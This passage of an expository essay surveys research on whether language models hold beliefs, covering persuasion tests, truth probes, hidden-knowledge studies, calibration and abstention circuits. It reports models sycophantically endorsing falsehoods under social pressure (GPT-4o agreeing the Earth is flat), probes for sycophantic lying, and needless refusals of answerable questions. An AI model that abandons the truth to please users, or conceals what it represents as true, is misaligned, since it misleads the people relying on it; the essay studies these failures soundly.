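A defender of representations can reply that behaviour is ambiguous too. A model that changes its answer after a debate may have changed its belief, taken up a different role or begun trying to please the user. Friedman and Duede themselves allow that a stated belief need not be an actual one. Researchers could also apply Bratman's distinction inside the model by keeping the evidence the same, making an error more harmful, and checking whether the state that represents March 12 changes or only the answer does. In the Othello experiments, researchers combined both methods by altering internal states and observing the moves. The objection is therefore strong against a probe tested on a single list of sentences, but much weaker against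 internal evidence in general. Researchers still need behaviour to decide which internal state should be called a belief.

### Whether models keep their basic commitments

People can usually go on believing that the Earth is round even when they can't answer a clever argument against it. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested whether language models protect any of their commitments in this way. It used five claims: that the Earth is round, that the Apollo landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4.

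Each dialogue began with a false statement, such as "The Earth is flat", which the model rejected. The researchers then challenged the model up to 20 times without giving evidence about the claim itself. They argued that the model merely repeats training data it can't check, appealed to friendship or partnership, used the model's earlier concessions against it, or criticized its way of arguing. A model "capitulated" if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement, but not if it admitted uncertainty while still affirming the truth. The researchers ran each dialogue five times and counted even one capitulation as a failure.

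All eight models from October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave in, typically within three to eight turns, and appeals to the relationship were enough to make them do so. When asked to trust the user's judgement over its own, GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat and described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp.

The eight successors tested in February 2026 differed more among themselves. In a supplement to an earlier version of the study, Sokol and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini gave way on all five claims, while GPT-5.2 held firm in all 65 turns. Claude Opus 4.6 pointed out the manipulation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended one conversation. Gemini 3 Pro agreed that evolution is false, then took it back under further pressure. But when the researchers instructed GPT-5.2 to be friendly, it responded to a long argument by withdrawing its claim that the Moon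 landings happened. When pressed for a number, it put the probability at 50%.

In the revised paper, Sokol and colleagues report that the resistant models also eventually gave way, after philosophical arguments about their lack of certainty and attacks on their style of debate. They conclude only that models don't always protect these commitments. This narrow conclusion is reasonable, because their method can show that a failure happens but not how often. They count suspending judgement together with asserting a falsehood, and they include neither human participants nor less basic beliefs for comparison. The paper also describes the procedure inconsistently, in one place as a fixed sequence of 20 turns and in another as an adaptive dialogue that stopped at the first capitulation.

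The models that gave way defended the claim while they could produce a rebuttal and withdrew it when they couldn't. None first kept the claim while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument. Sokol and colleagues interpret this as the models treating even arithmetic as contested. It could also reflect training to be agreeable and concede good points, with no change in what the models represent as true.

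Training can change such resistance. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports that further training on persuasive attacks brought GPT-4o-mini to 98.6% robustness and raised Mistral 7B from 35.7% to 79.3%, but left Llama models below 14%. Sokol and colleagues would count resistance as a sign of core belief, whether it came from pretraining or post-training, if it extended to new kinds of pressure and to claims the model hadn't been specially trained to defend. Resistance doesn't imply good judgement, however, since models often defend implanted falsehoods too.

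### Observations that would separate the positions

A first test is to ask the model for Mara Lind's birthday in a hundred separate sessions, with varied wording and a temperature of 1. The answers should mostly agree if the model has a false belief about the date, and vary widely if it is improvising a character who knows the date. Agreement wouldn't refute Shanahan, who also expects it when a character repeats an error in the weights, but wide variation would count against a belief in any particular date.

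A second test is to give the model a task that depends on the date without mentioning it, such as planning the office's March events. Dennett and Schwitzgebel would expect a real belief to affect the plan. If "March 12" appears only in answer to direct questions, the model has at most a small part of the cluster of dispositions.

Sokol and colleagues suggest examining a model's internal states when it gives in to a user. Suppose it has just agreed that the Earth is flat. If a state representing a round Earth persists and still guides its answers about flight routes, the agreement was a misreport or a piece of acting. If that state has also changed, the case for a change of belief is stronger. Bender and Koller would expect a text-only model to contain patterns of word use, but nothing that represents the Earth.

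The bullshit thesis is easiest to challenge where errors have consequences. If a warning about those consequences made a model withhold invented birthdays but keep giving correct capitals, truth would seem to make some difference to what it says. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* sets out a related test of whether a model backs down less often on answers in which it has more confidence. A speaker indifferent to truth would have no reason to do this, but a model might do it just because its training text repeats some answers more often.

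None of these tests would show whether belief requires conscious experience, or whether a state counts as a belief only if it was selected for truth. Two people could agree on every answer, plan and internal state of a model and still disagree about these questions.

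## Can a model's view of what is true be read from its internal states?

Researchers can test whether a model's internal states differ consistently between true and false statements, which is a narrower question than whether the model has beliefs. If the states do differ this way, someone examining them might be able to tell whether a model that answers "March 12" is guessing, repeating an error from its training text, or misreporting a date it has stored.

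### Building a truth probe

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states without changing the model. They begin with a large set of statements they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia". They run each one through the model and record the vector at one layer, generally at the last token, where attention has gathered information from the whole sentence. The probe receives this vector instead of the words, along with the label "true" or "false" during training.

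Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical linear probe. With *h* for the recorded vector and *μ* for the average vector over the training statements, the probability it gives to "true" is

$$p = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot (h - \mu)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the numbers in *w* until true statements get high probabilities and false ones get low ones. Researchers call *w* a truth direction because moving a vector along it raises the probability of "true". Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models they tested, has vectors of 4,096 numbers. With vectors of only two numbers, *w* = (2, −1) and *h* − *μ* = (1, 0.5) would give *z* = 1.5 and a probability of 82%.

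The researchers then test the probe on new topics. A probe trained on statements about cities may have learned something that applies only to cities, but if it also works on statements about animals, it has learned something more general. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

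In an early attempt, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) used probes that were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. Marks and Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that a very simple method worked as well as a trained classifier. They subtracted the average vector of the false statements from the average vector of the true ones and used the resulting direction to tell the two apart. They also asked a model whether a statement was true and found that altering its internal states along this direction shifted its answer.

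### Searching for truth without labels

These probes need labelled statements, so they can learn only from questions people have already settled. In 2022 Collin Burns and others proposed contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It relies on a statement and its negation having opposite truth values.

The researcher writes each statement in two forms, *x*<sup>+</sup> and *x*<sup>−</sup>, for example "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and records the model's internal state for each. Subtracting the average of each group from its members stops the probe from succeeding merely by detecting the word "not". The probe gives each form a probability of being true, and training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

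$$L = \bigl(p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\bigr)^2 + \min\bigl(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\bigr)^2$$

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by giving 50% to everything, so the second term penalizes pairs in which neither form gets a low probability.

| "Paris is in France" | "Paris is not in France" | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
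| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The method often did better than asking the model, but its loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". The last row has the same loss as the first, although its probabilities are the wrong way round. The researcher therefore has to work out afterwards which end means "true".

A deeper problem is that nothing in the method favours truth over other properties that belong to exactly one member of each pair. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann pointed this out, and Farquhar and others made a similar argument in 2023. For example, if a novel places Paris in Italy, one sentence in each pair is still true in the novel and the other false, so a probe for truth in the novel could reach a loss of zero. A probe for what most Westerners believe could too, provided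 they have an opinion on every pair.

### The trouble with "not"

In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods and found that they failed to generalize in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's data contained sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". On common facts, adding negated sentences cut the accuracy of their probes from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. This happened even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. Contrast-consistent search also gave unreliable results when the researchers rephrased sentences using negations, even though it trains on them.

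Poulis and colleagues found part of the cause in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. A probe trained on plain sentences about cities was nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 its AUC on negated sentences was close to 0. It classified "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false, as one would expect if these layers register only that Paris and Australia don't go together. By the middle layers, the probe classified both kinds of sentence well. Researchers who look at a single early layer can therefore mistake a surface feature for a representation of truth.

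Probes also had trouble with statements that require some working out. Poulis and colleagues tested equations such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" and sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. For these statements, probes could read truth only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts generalized much less well. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the truth direction and could improve generalization to simple facts.

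*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that changing the register, or style of language, left the truth direction for medical questions largely intact. Switching to another collection of questions disrupted it far more, even when both collections came from medical exams. A developer who has validated a probe on one exam therefore can't assume it works on another.

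### Four requirements

A probe can be accurate on its test set and still detect something other than belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four requirements that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like. Each requirement is a matter of degree.

The first requirement is accuracy, meaning that the probe's readings should be mostly right on subjects where the model can be expected to have true beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell's probes fail this requirement on test sets with negations. Accuracy can't identify beliefs by itself, because researchers can measure it only on settled facts, where a probe may be detecting expert opinion instead, as Friedman and Duede warned. Also, if a model that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents believes that cakes bake at 450°F, a probe that correctly detects this belief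 is marked as wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model trained on misleading text might have reasonable but false beliefs, but they prefer accuracy as a starting point because it is easier to test than reasonableness and helps explain why models perform well.

Coherence requires the readings to be logically consistent. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading, and the method should also work on sentences joined by "and" or "or". Researchers can check this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a probe that labels both claims true must be wrong about one of them. Contrast-consistent search fails this test when a negation changes its reading of what is really the same claim.

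Uniformity requires one way of decoding truth to work across subjects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a case where this doesn't hold. Its probes on Llama-3.3-70B generalized well between five types of truth, but a probe trained on sycophantic lying, in which a model says what the user wants to hear, didn't transfer to them. A probe trained on another form of lying also failed to transfer, with an AUC of about 0.28, well below chance. A single probe trained on all the types at once did well on all of them, so some shared direction exists. In versions of the models without post-training, the direction for sycophancy was much closer to those for the other types, which suggests that post-training separates them.

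Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could hardly use a probe to find out what it believes about a new subject.

The last requirement, use, is that the model relies on the representation when it produces text. Suppose a model is asked whether it would recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. Researchers find a state that seems to represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, and shift it towards "false". If the model switches to the newspaper, that is evidence it was using the state. If it still recommends the umbrella because it keeps people dry, the state fails the requirement, even if a probe can read it accurately.

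Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four requirements in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, published at ACL, a leading language technology conference. They trained linear probes, with controls, on two kinds of internal state in language models that generate text one token at a time. The first was the vector that passes from layer to layer, and the second was the output of single attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer.

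| Requirement | How they tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probes on true and false statements | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes moved between datasets | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on diverse data | Truth directions consistent across subjects |
| Use | Shifting internal states along the probe's direction | Reliable changes in later behaviour |

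The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support the view that language models have beliefs under some philosophical theories, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays.

This is the best evidence so far that one kind of representation can meet all four requirements reasonably well, but two of the results are weaker than they look. A successful shift shows that a direction can change behaviour, but the model may not normally rely on that direction. Similarly, a successful edit to the weights doesn't show where the model stored a fact. Training on diverse data also selects for whatever the subjects have in common, so it may find a shared direction even in a model that mostly uses separate ones. The moderate coherence is consistent with *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability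 in Large Language Models*.

A probe's results also depend on how researchers set up the task. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes the assumptions that truth and falsehood lie at opposite ends of a single axis and that correct labels can stand in for what the model knows. Both assumptions are a problem in the Mara Lind example. If her birthday is May 3, the label for "Mara Lind's birthday is March 12" is "false", but a model that was never given the date has nothing that corresponds to that label. A probe with only two categories must still classify the sentence as true or false. Its output is also not necessarily a degree of belief, since some kinds of probe learn only where to draw the boundary between categories.

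A truth probe may instead measure how likely or coherent a statement sounds. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises this possibility about its own probes but offers some evidence that they detect more than plausibility. The study compared falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed with falsehoods that nobody believed at the time. The direction that separated the two groups was almost at right angles to the truth direction. So at least in that setting, the truth probe wasn't just detecting whether people had once found a statement believable.

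### Correct answers that a model doesn't give

Hadas Orgad and others reported in 2024 that a model's internal states sometimes encode the correct answer while the model generates a wrong one. They probed the states at the answer's tokens and used a probe to choose the best of 30 generated answers. Their probes transferred between similar tasks but not between different kinds of task.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave this idea a precise definition. They took about 1,700 questions that are hard to guess, about who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label represents a musician. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. A scoring method then rated every answer. A model's knowledge of a fact, relative to that method, is

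$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer}}$$

If a probe on the internal states gives a clearly higher *K* than any method based on the model's output probabilities, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge. One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 in question is a bus, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

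| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

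Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so its ranking is informative here. Its scores are not, because even the top answer, "Volvo Buses", gets less than 50%. Read as a degree of belief, that score would mean the model considers the answer more likely false than true.

Across the three models, *K* was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best method based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had been added to the sampled answers wherever it was missing.

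A later study, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), suggests a less mysterious explanation for some apparent hidden knowledge. It tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on 1,200 logic problems that asked whether a conclusion followed from the premises. The model answered "YES" every time and was right in half the cases. A probe trained on the model's internal states distinguished valid from invalid arguments with an AUC of 0.96, even on forms of argument that weren't in the probe's training data.

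But the researchers didn't need a probe to find most of this information. The difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" already had an AUC of 0.89. The difference was usually larger for valid conclusions, but "YES" always scored higher, so the model always answered "YES". Moving the cut-off point raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing the model four worked examples raised it about as much. The probe's advantage in AUC over the model's own scores was 0.076 for this model and only 0.008 for one with 8 billion weights. The larger model also failed on 113 of its 1,200 free-form answers because they contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

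Villuri and colleagues therefore distinguish a model whose output scores rank the answers well but whose cut-off is wrong from one whose internal states contain a verdict that its output scores don't reflect. In a third kind of case, the internal states contain no verdict. The researchers tested this with a puzzle in which an ant moves around a grid and the model must judge a claim about where the ant ends up. On long paths, the probe's AUC was 0.58 and that of the output scores was 0.54, so the model had apparently failed to track the ant's position. On short paths, the figures were 0.70 and 0.59, so the internal states may have contained a verdict that the output scores only partly reflected.

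### Does the model have the answer, or does the probe work it out?

The optimistic reading of Gekhman and colleagues' results is that the model encodes more knowledge than its answers show. A misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap they found, because *K* depends only on how the answers rank, and raising every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. Their probe also can't simply have memorized the facts, because it was linear and they trained it on 2,000 other questions. They removed overlaps between the training and test questions, so the probe wasn't trained on the answers to test questions such as who built the B58 bus.

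The probe's training data was chosen to reduce the chance that it would learn something other than which answers are right. The wrong answers were ones the model itself had generated. If they had all been invented, the probe could have learned to recognize answers the model finds unlikely. The training questions were mostly ones the model had answered correctly, each paired with a wrong answer to the same question. Mixing questions the model could answer with questions it couldn't might have taught the probe to detect whether the model knows an answer at all, rather than which answer is right.

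A sceptical reading is that the probe learned a general rule for picking good answers, which the model itself never applies. In the Volvo example, only the two correct answers share a word with the question, so a probe that had learned to favour such answers would get the question right without using any information about buses. Findings by Villuri and colleagues make this reading plausible. They had models generate answers freely, then compared probes on internal states with a simple classifier that used ten features of the visible text. When they moved both to new data, the classifier did as well as the probes or better. They also found that crude labels for correctness could create an apparent signal where there was none.

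I expect some of the 40% gap to survive a control of this kind, since a shared word won't often identify someone's husband or wife, but it's hard to say how much. *LUMOS* (2026) identifies another problem, which is that studies of what models know rarely check what the models saw in training. Without that check, nobody can tell whether a model lacks a fact or has it and fails to produce it.

An experiment with invented people could settle much of this. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same text, but one copy's training text would also include documents giving randomly chosen birthdays for a thousand invented officials, including Mara Lind. For each copy, they would train a probe on half of the officials and test it on the other half. Each wrong date in the test would be another official's birthday, so that neither the name nor the date alone would show whether the pairing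 was correct. The ant puzzle used the same method, with every false position being the true end of some other path.

The probe should do no better than chance on the copy that never read the documents. If it does better, it is using some clue in the test, which the researchers would have to find and remove. On the other copy, the useful test cases are the officials whose birthdays the model gets wrong. If the model's output probabilities rank the true dates as well as the probe does, the information reaches the output and is lost when the program picks a token. If only the probe ranks them well, the weights hold information that the output probabilities don't reflect.

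That would not show whether the model can use the information. To test this, the researchers could replace the internal state that seems to carry Mara Lind's birthday with the corresponding state for an official born on another day, then ask the model when to post her card. If the posting date changes to match, the model was relying on the stored date and misreported it when it answered "March 12." If the posting date stays the same, the probe has probably assembled the birthday from pieces of information that the model itself never combines.

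## Can a model tell what it does not know?

If a model never learned Mara Lind's birthday, its internal states contain no date for a probe to find. They might still indicate that the date is missing, and the model could then decline to answer. Axiom 5 of epistemic logic similarly assumes that an agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't. A model that answers "March 12" anyway may have no internal sign of its ignorance, or may have one that doesn't change its answer.

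### Asking the model

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried the most direct method, which was to show a model a question and an answer it had given, then ask whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the model's probability of answering "(A)" P(True). Their models came from the AI company Anthropic, had between 800 million and 52 billion weights, and mostly had no post-training.

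Without examples in the prompt, the models' estimates of the probability that an answer was correct were poorly calibrated, typically near 50%. With 20 worked examples, calibration was reasonably good, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. Models of every size were better at judging a smaller model's answers than a larger one's. Judging its own answers is especially hard for a model because the weights that made a wrong answer probable may also make it look right.

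Showing the model five of its own answers before asking whether one of them was correct improved its judgment, at least for questions with short answers. In the paper's example, the answers to "Who was the third president of the United States?" are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington. The spread suggests that any one of the answers could be wrong, and Jefferson, the right answer, is the only one that appears twice.

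The models were much worse at rejecting every listed answer. They were well calibrated on ordinary multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but accuracy and calibration both dropped sharply when "none of the above" replaced the last option. Even the largest model chose it too rarely. A model can therefore be well calibrated on a list of options by comparing them with each other, even if it can't reliably judge whether the best one is good enough.

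Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They called this estimate P(IK), for "I know". For each question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". For the question about Mara Lind's birthday, nearly all 30 labels would be "I don't know", since a guessed date is almost always wrong.

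The table gives the largest model's AUC, which here is the chance that the model assigns a higher P(IK) to a question it usually gets right than to one it usually gets wrong.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
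| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia alone carried over well to arithmetic but poorly to story completion, where the model gave nearly every question a low score. Word problems were in neither training set, so the 0.752 on them is the table's best evidence of a general ability, though one that is far from reliable.

A high P(IK) might also mean only that a question is easy for anyone. To check this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's. P(IK) also rose when they added a relevant source to the prompt, which the question's difficulty alone can't explain. Still, a model could correctly decline to give Mara Lind's birthday just because it had learned that hardly anyone knows the birthdays of minor officials. People use the same kind of reasoning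 when asked for a stranger's telephone number, and a reliabilist would have no objection to it.

### Confidence after post-training

Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested models that had been through post-training. These models' probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, because post-training concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. For example, if the score for "(A)" is 5 higher than the score for "(B)", the model gives "(A)" a probability of 99.3% at a temperature of 1 and 88.1% at 2.5. The same temperature worked on all three tests, which suggests that post-training had mostly exaggerated the differences between scores without destroying the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might do damage that changing the temperature could not fix.

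Users rarely see these probabilities, so researchers now often ask a model to state its confidence. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models this way, including GPT 5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on 38 tasks. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, as well as six other things, such as its ability and how much effort the task had taken. Stated confidence was persistently too high in both large and small models.

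In most cases another rating predicted failure better than confidence did. On the standard tasks, the best rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 10.1 percentage points of AUC for proprietary models and 8.4 points for open ones. Picking the best of several ratings after seeing the results exaggerates the gain, but effort and ability did better so consistently that chance is an unlikely explanation. Effort ratings were also less over-optimistic. The researchers take no position on whether any of the ratings reflect real self-monitoring.

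This helps only a little with the question about Mara Lind. Effort predicted failure best on reasoning tasks, but ability and confidence predicted it better on recall tasks, where making up a date takes no more work than remembering one.

The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that leading models still give confident wrong answers at significant rates. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes this finding and a warning that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems because they miss the signs of error. People have fewer signs to notice when a system sounds equally sure of its right and wrong answers.

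### Comparing several answers

Another approach checks whether a model gives the same answer twice, instead of relying on the model's descriptions of itself. Sebastian Farquhar and others developed a measure for this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The measure is meant to detect what they call confabulations, which are claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

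The program samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "March 12" and "the twelfth of March" count as one answer. If *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of samples in group *c*, the semantic entropy is, in its simplest form,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose a model answers the question about Mara Lind ten times, with "March 12" five times, "May 3" three times and "July 1" twice. Then

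$$H = -(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 1.03$$

in units called nats. Ten different dates would give about 2.30, and ten identical ones would give 0. The grouping matters because differences of wording would otherwise look like doubt. If the five answers of "March 12" came in three different wordings, two of them used twice and one once, counting each wording separately would raise the result from 1.03 to 1.56, although the model disagrees with itself no more than before.

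*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends the method as a safety check for medical use and reports that it detected errors consistently better than the probabilities of individual tokens did. The method requires no retraining and no access to the model's internal states, but the model has to generate every answer several times.

Low entropy does not guarantee that an answer is true. If a web page in the training text gave the wrong date and the model learned it well, all ten samples may read "March 12" and the entropy will be 0, as it would be for a correct date. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately exclude such errors from their definition, along with systematic failures of reasoning and lies told in pursuit of a reward, because they think it unhelpful to group such different mechanisms together. Sampling at a temperature close to zero would also produce ten identical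 answers, even if the model were guessing.

High entropy can also be misleading when a question has many right answers, and the 30-sample method doesn't suit such questions either. In a footnote, Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer" between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four, so it seems to know the answer fairly well by the 30-sample method. Its answers will also be scattered across the range, so it seems to have no idea by semantic entropy.

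### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looked for inconsistency in chatbots that the public uses. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the benchmark, in which staff asked the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, starting in mid-July 2026, and scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive political questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

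The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and describes several of their errors. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models gave the correct answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek stated that Keir Starmer was still prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as the amount of a weekly payment to asylum seekers that had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

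Gemini also made a different kind of error. When asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026, it subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total of 14,526 up to 1 August and reported 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals on 1 August.

Repeated sampling might have caught the football error, if the answers varied within a day as well as between days. It would be much less likely to catch an old payment rate that a model repeats every time. Changes over ten weeks also don't show that a model was guessing, because the developer may have updated the chatbot or a web search may have returned different pages. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, thought the real problem was that answers had the same confident tone whether they were right, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet.

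### Recognizing a name

A model might also register its ignorance before it produces any answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found circuits for recognizing entities, such as people. A circuit is a small set of a model's parts that together produce some behaviour. The studies traced some hallucinations to misfires in these circuits.

Suppose a model declines by default to answer questions about specific people, and recognizing a person's name suppresses this default. The model would answer a question about a famous actor but say "I don't know" when asked about "Mara Lind", a name it has never encountered. This mechanism fails when a name is only partly familiar. If a few newspaper captions in the training text had mentioned Mara Lind, her name might be familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model never learned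 her birthday. If asked for her birthday, it would then make up a date.

The weakness of such a mechanism is that it responds to the person rather than the fact being asked about. A model's training data may include a great deal about someone but not her birthday.

### Why models answer anyway

Nguyen and colleagues asked why a model with internal signs that a question has no answer would still give one. They compared the scores that the model computes for its first token. Some tokens begin an admission such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and the researchers counted all others as beginning an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

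$$\Delta = (\text{highest score for an answer token}) - (\text{highest score for an abstention token})$$

A margin of zero or more favours answering. On one unanswerable question, a Qwen model had a margin of +3.25, so at a temperature of 1 its leading answer token was about 26 times as probable as its leading abstention token. The sign of the margin correctly predicted whether models would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

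The study covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights and three sets of 1,000 questions. The first set mixed ordinary questions with ones that have no definite answer. The second asked about passages that, for some questions, only seemed to contain the answer. The third asked questions that required several documents, and the researchers made some of these unanswerable by removing one of the documents.

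The margin had an average AUC of 0.811, so an answerable question had a higher margin than an unanswerable one about 81% of the time. The models therefore carried information about which questions they should decline. But on average 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one of Google's Gemma models.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward part. They trained the gates twice to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, adding pressure to open every gate in one run and to close every gate in the other. They classified parts whose gates stayed open despite the closing pressure as promoting commitment, and those whose gates stayed shut despite the opening pressure as promoting abstention. Together, the two groups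 made up a median of 5.2% of a model's parts.

The parts that promote commitment were generally in earlier layers. Over the first 80% of the layers, the margin in favor of answering grew even on questions that the model went on to decline. The abstention parts reduced that margin only in the later layers, and often not by enough. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these models give unsupported answers because the correction fails to overturn the commitment, not because there is no sign of a problem.

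Amplifying the abstention parts of the models up to threefold reduced the share of unanswerable questions they answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. The two error rates were already similar before the intervention, so a stronger correction mostly replaces one error with the other. Even extreme amplification didn't eliminate unsupported answers.

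### A failure to notice or a failure to act?

If the information is in the model but the margin reflects it poorly, a better method of reading the same internal states should give better decisions. Nguyen and colleagues built a small neural network that uses the contributions of 16 to 64 parts of the circuit to decide whether the model should answer. It raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4%. A network of the same kind that used randomly chosen parts from outside the circuit averaged only 69.4%, so the added network alone doesn't explain the gain.

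By this measure, about 40% of the model's wrong decisions came from failing to use information it already had. The rest may reflect missing information, or information that this network couldn't read. The network may also account for part of the 40%, because it trained on labelled examples from the same three sets and could have learned what their unanswerable questions look like. The gain shrank to an average of 6.9 points on two other sets of questions.

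The network's main benefit, though, was to reduce needless refusals, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. Unsupported answers, the failure that the study set out to explain, fell only from about 30% to about 25%, assuming the two kinds of question were equally common, as the reported averages imply.

Nguyen and colleagues also studied only unanswerable questions, explicitly excluding wrong answers to questions that do have an answer. Mara Lind's birthday falls outside the study, because a clerk with the right file could look it up. Recognizing that nobody can know next year's election result, or that a passage never mentions a date, may require quite different processing from recognizing that a fact is missing from one's own weights. The largest models tested had 27 and 35 billion weights, and their gain averaged 6.3 points on new questions. None of the models tested was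 a frontier model, so the balance between the two failures could be different in the systems most people use.

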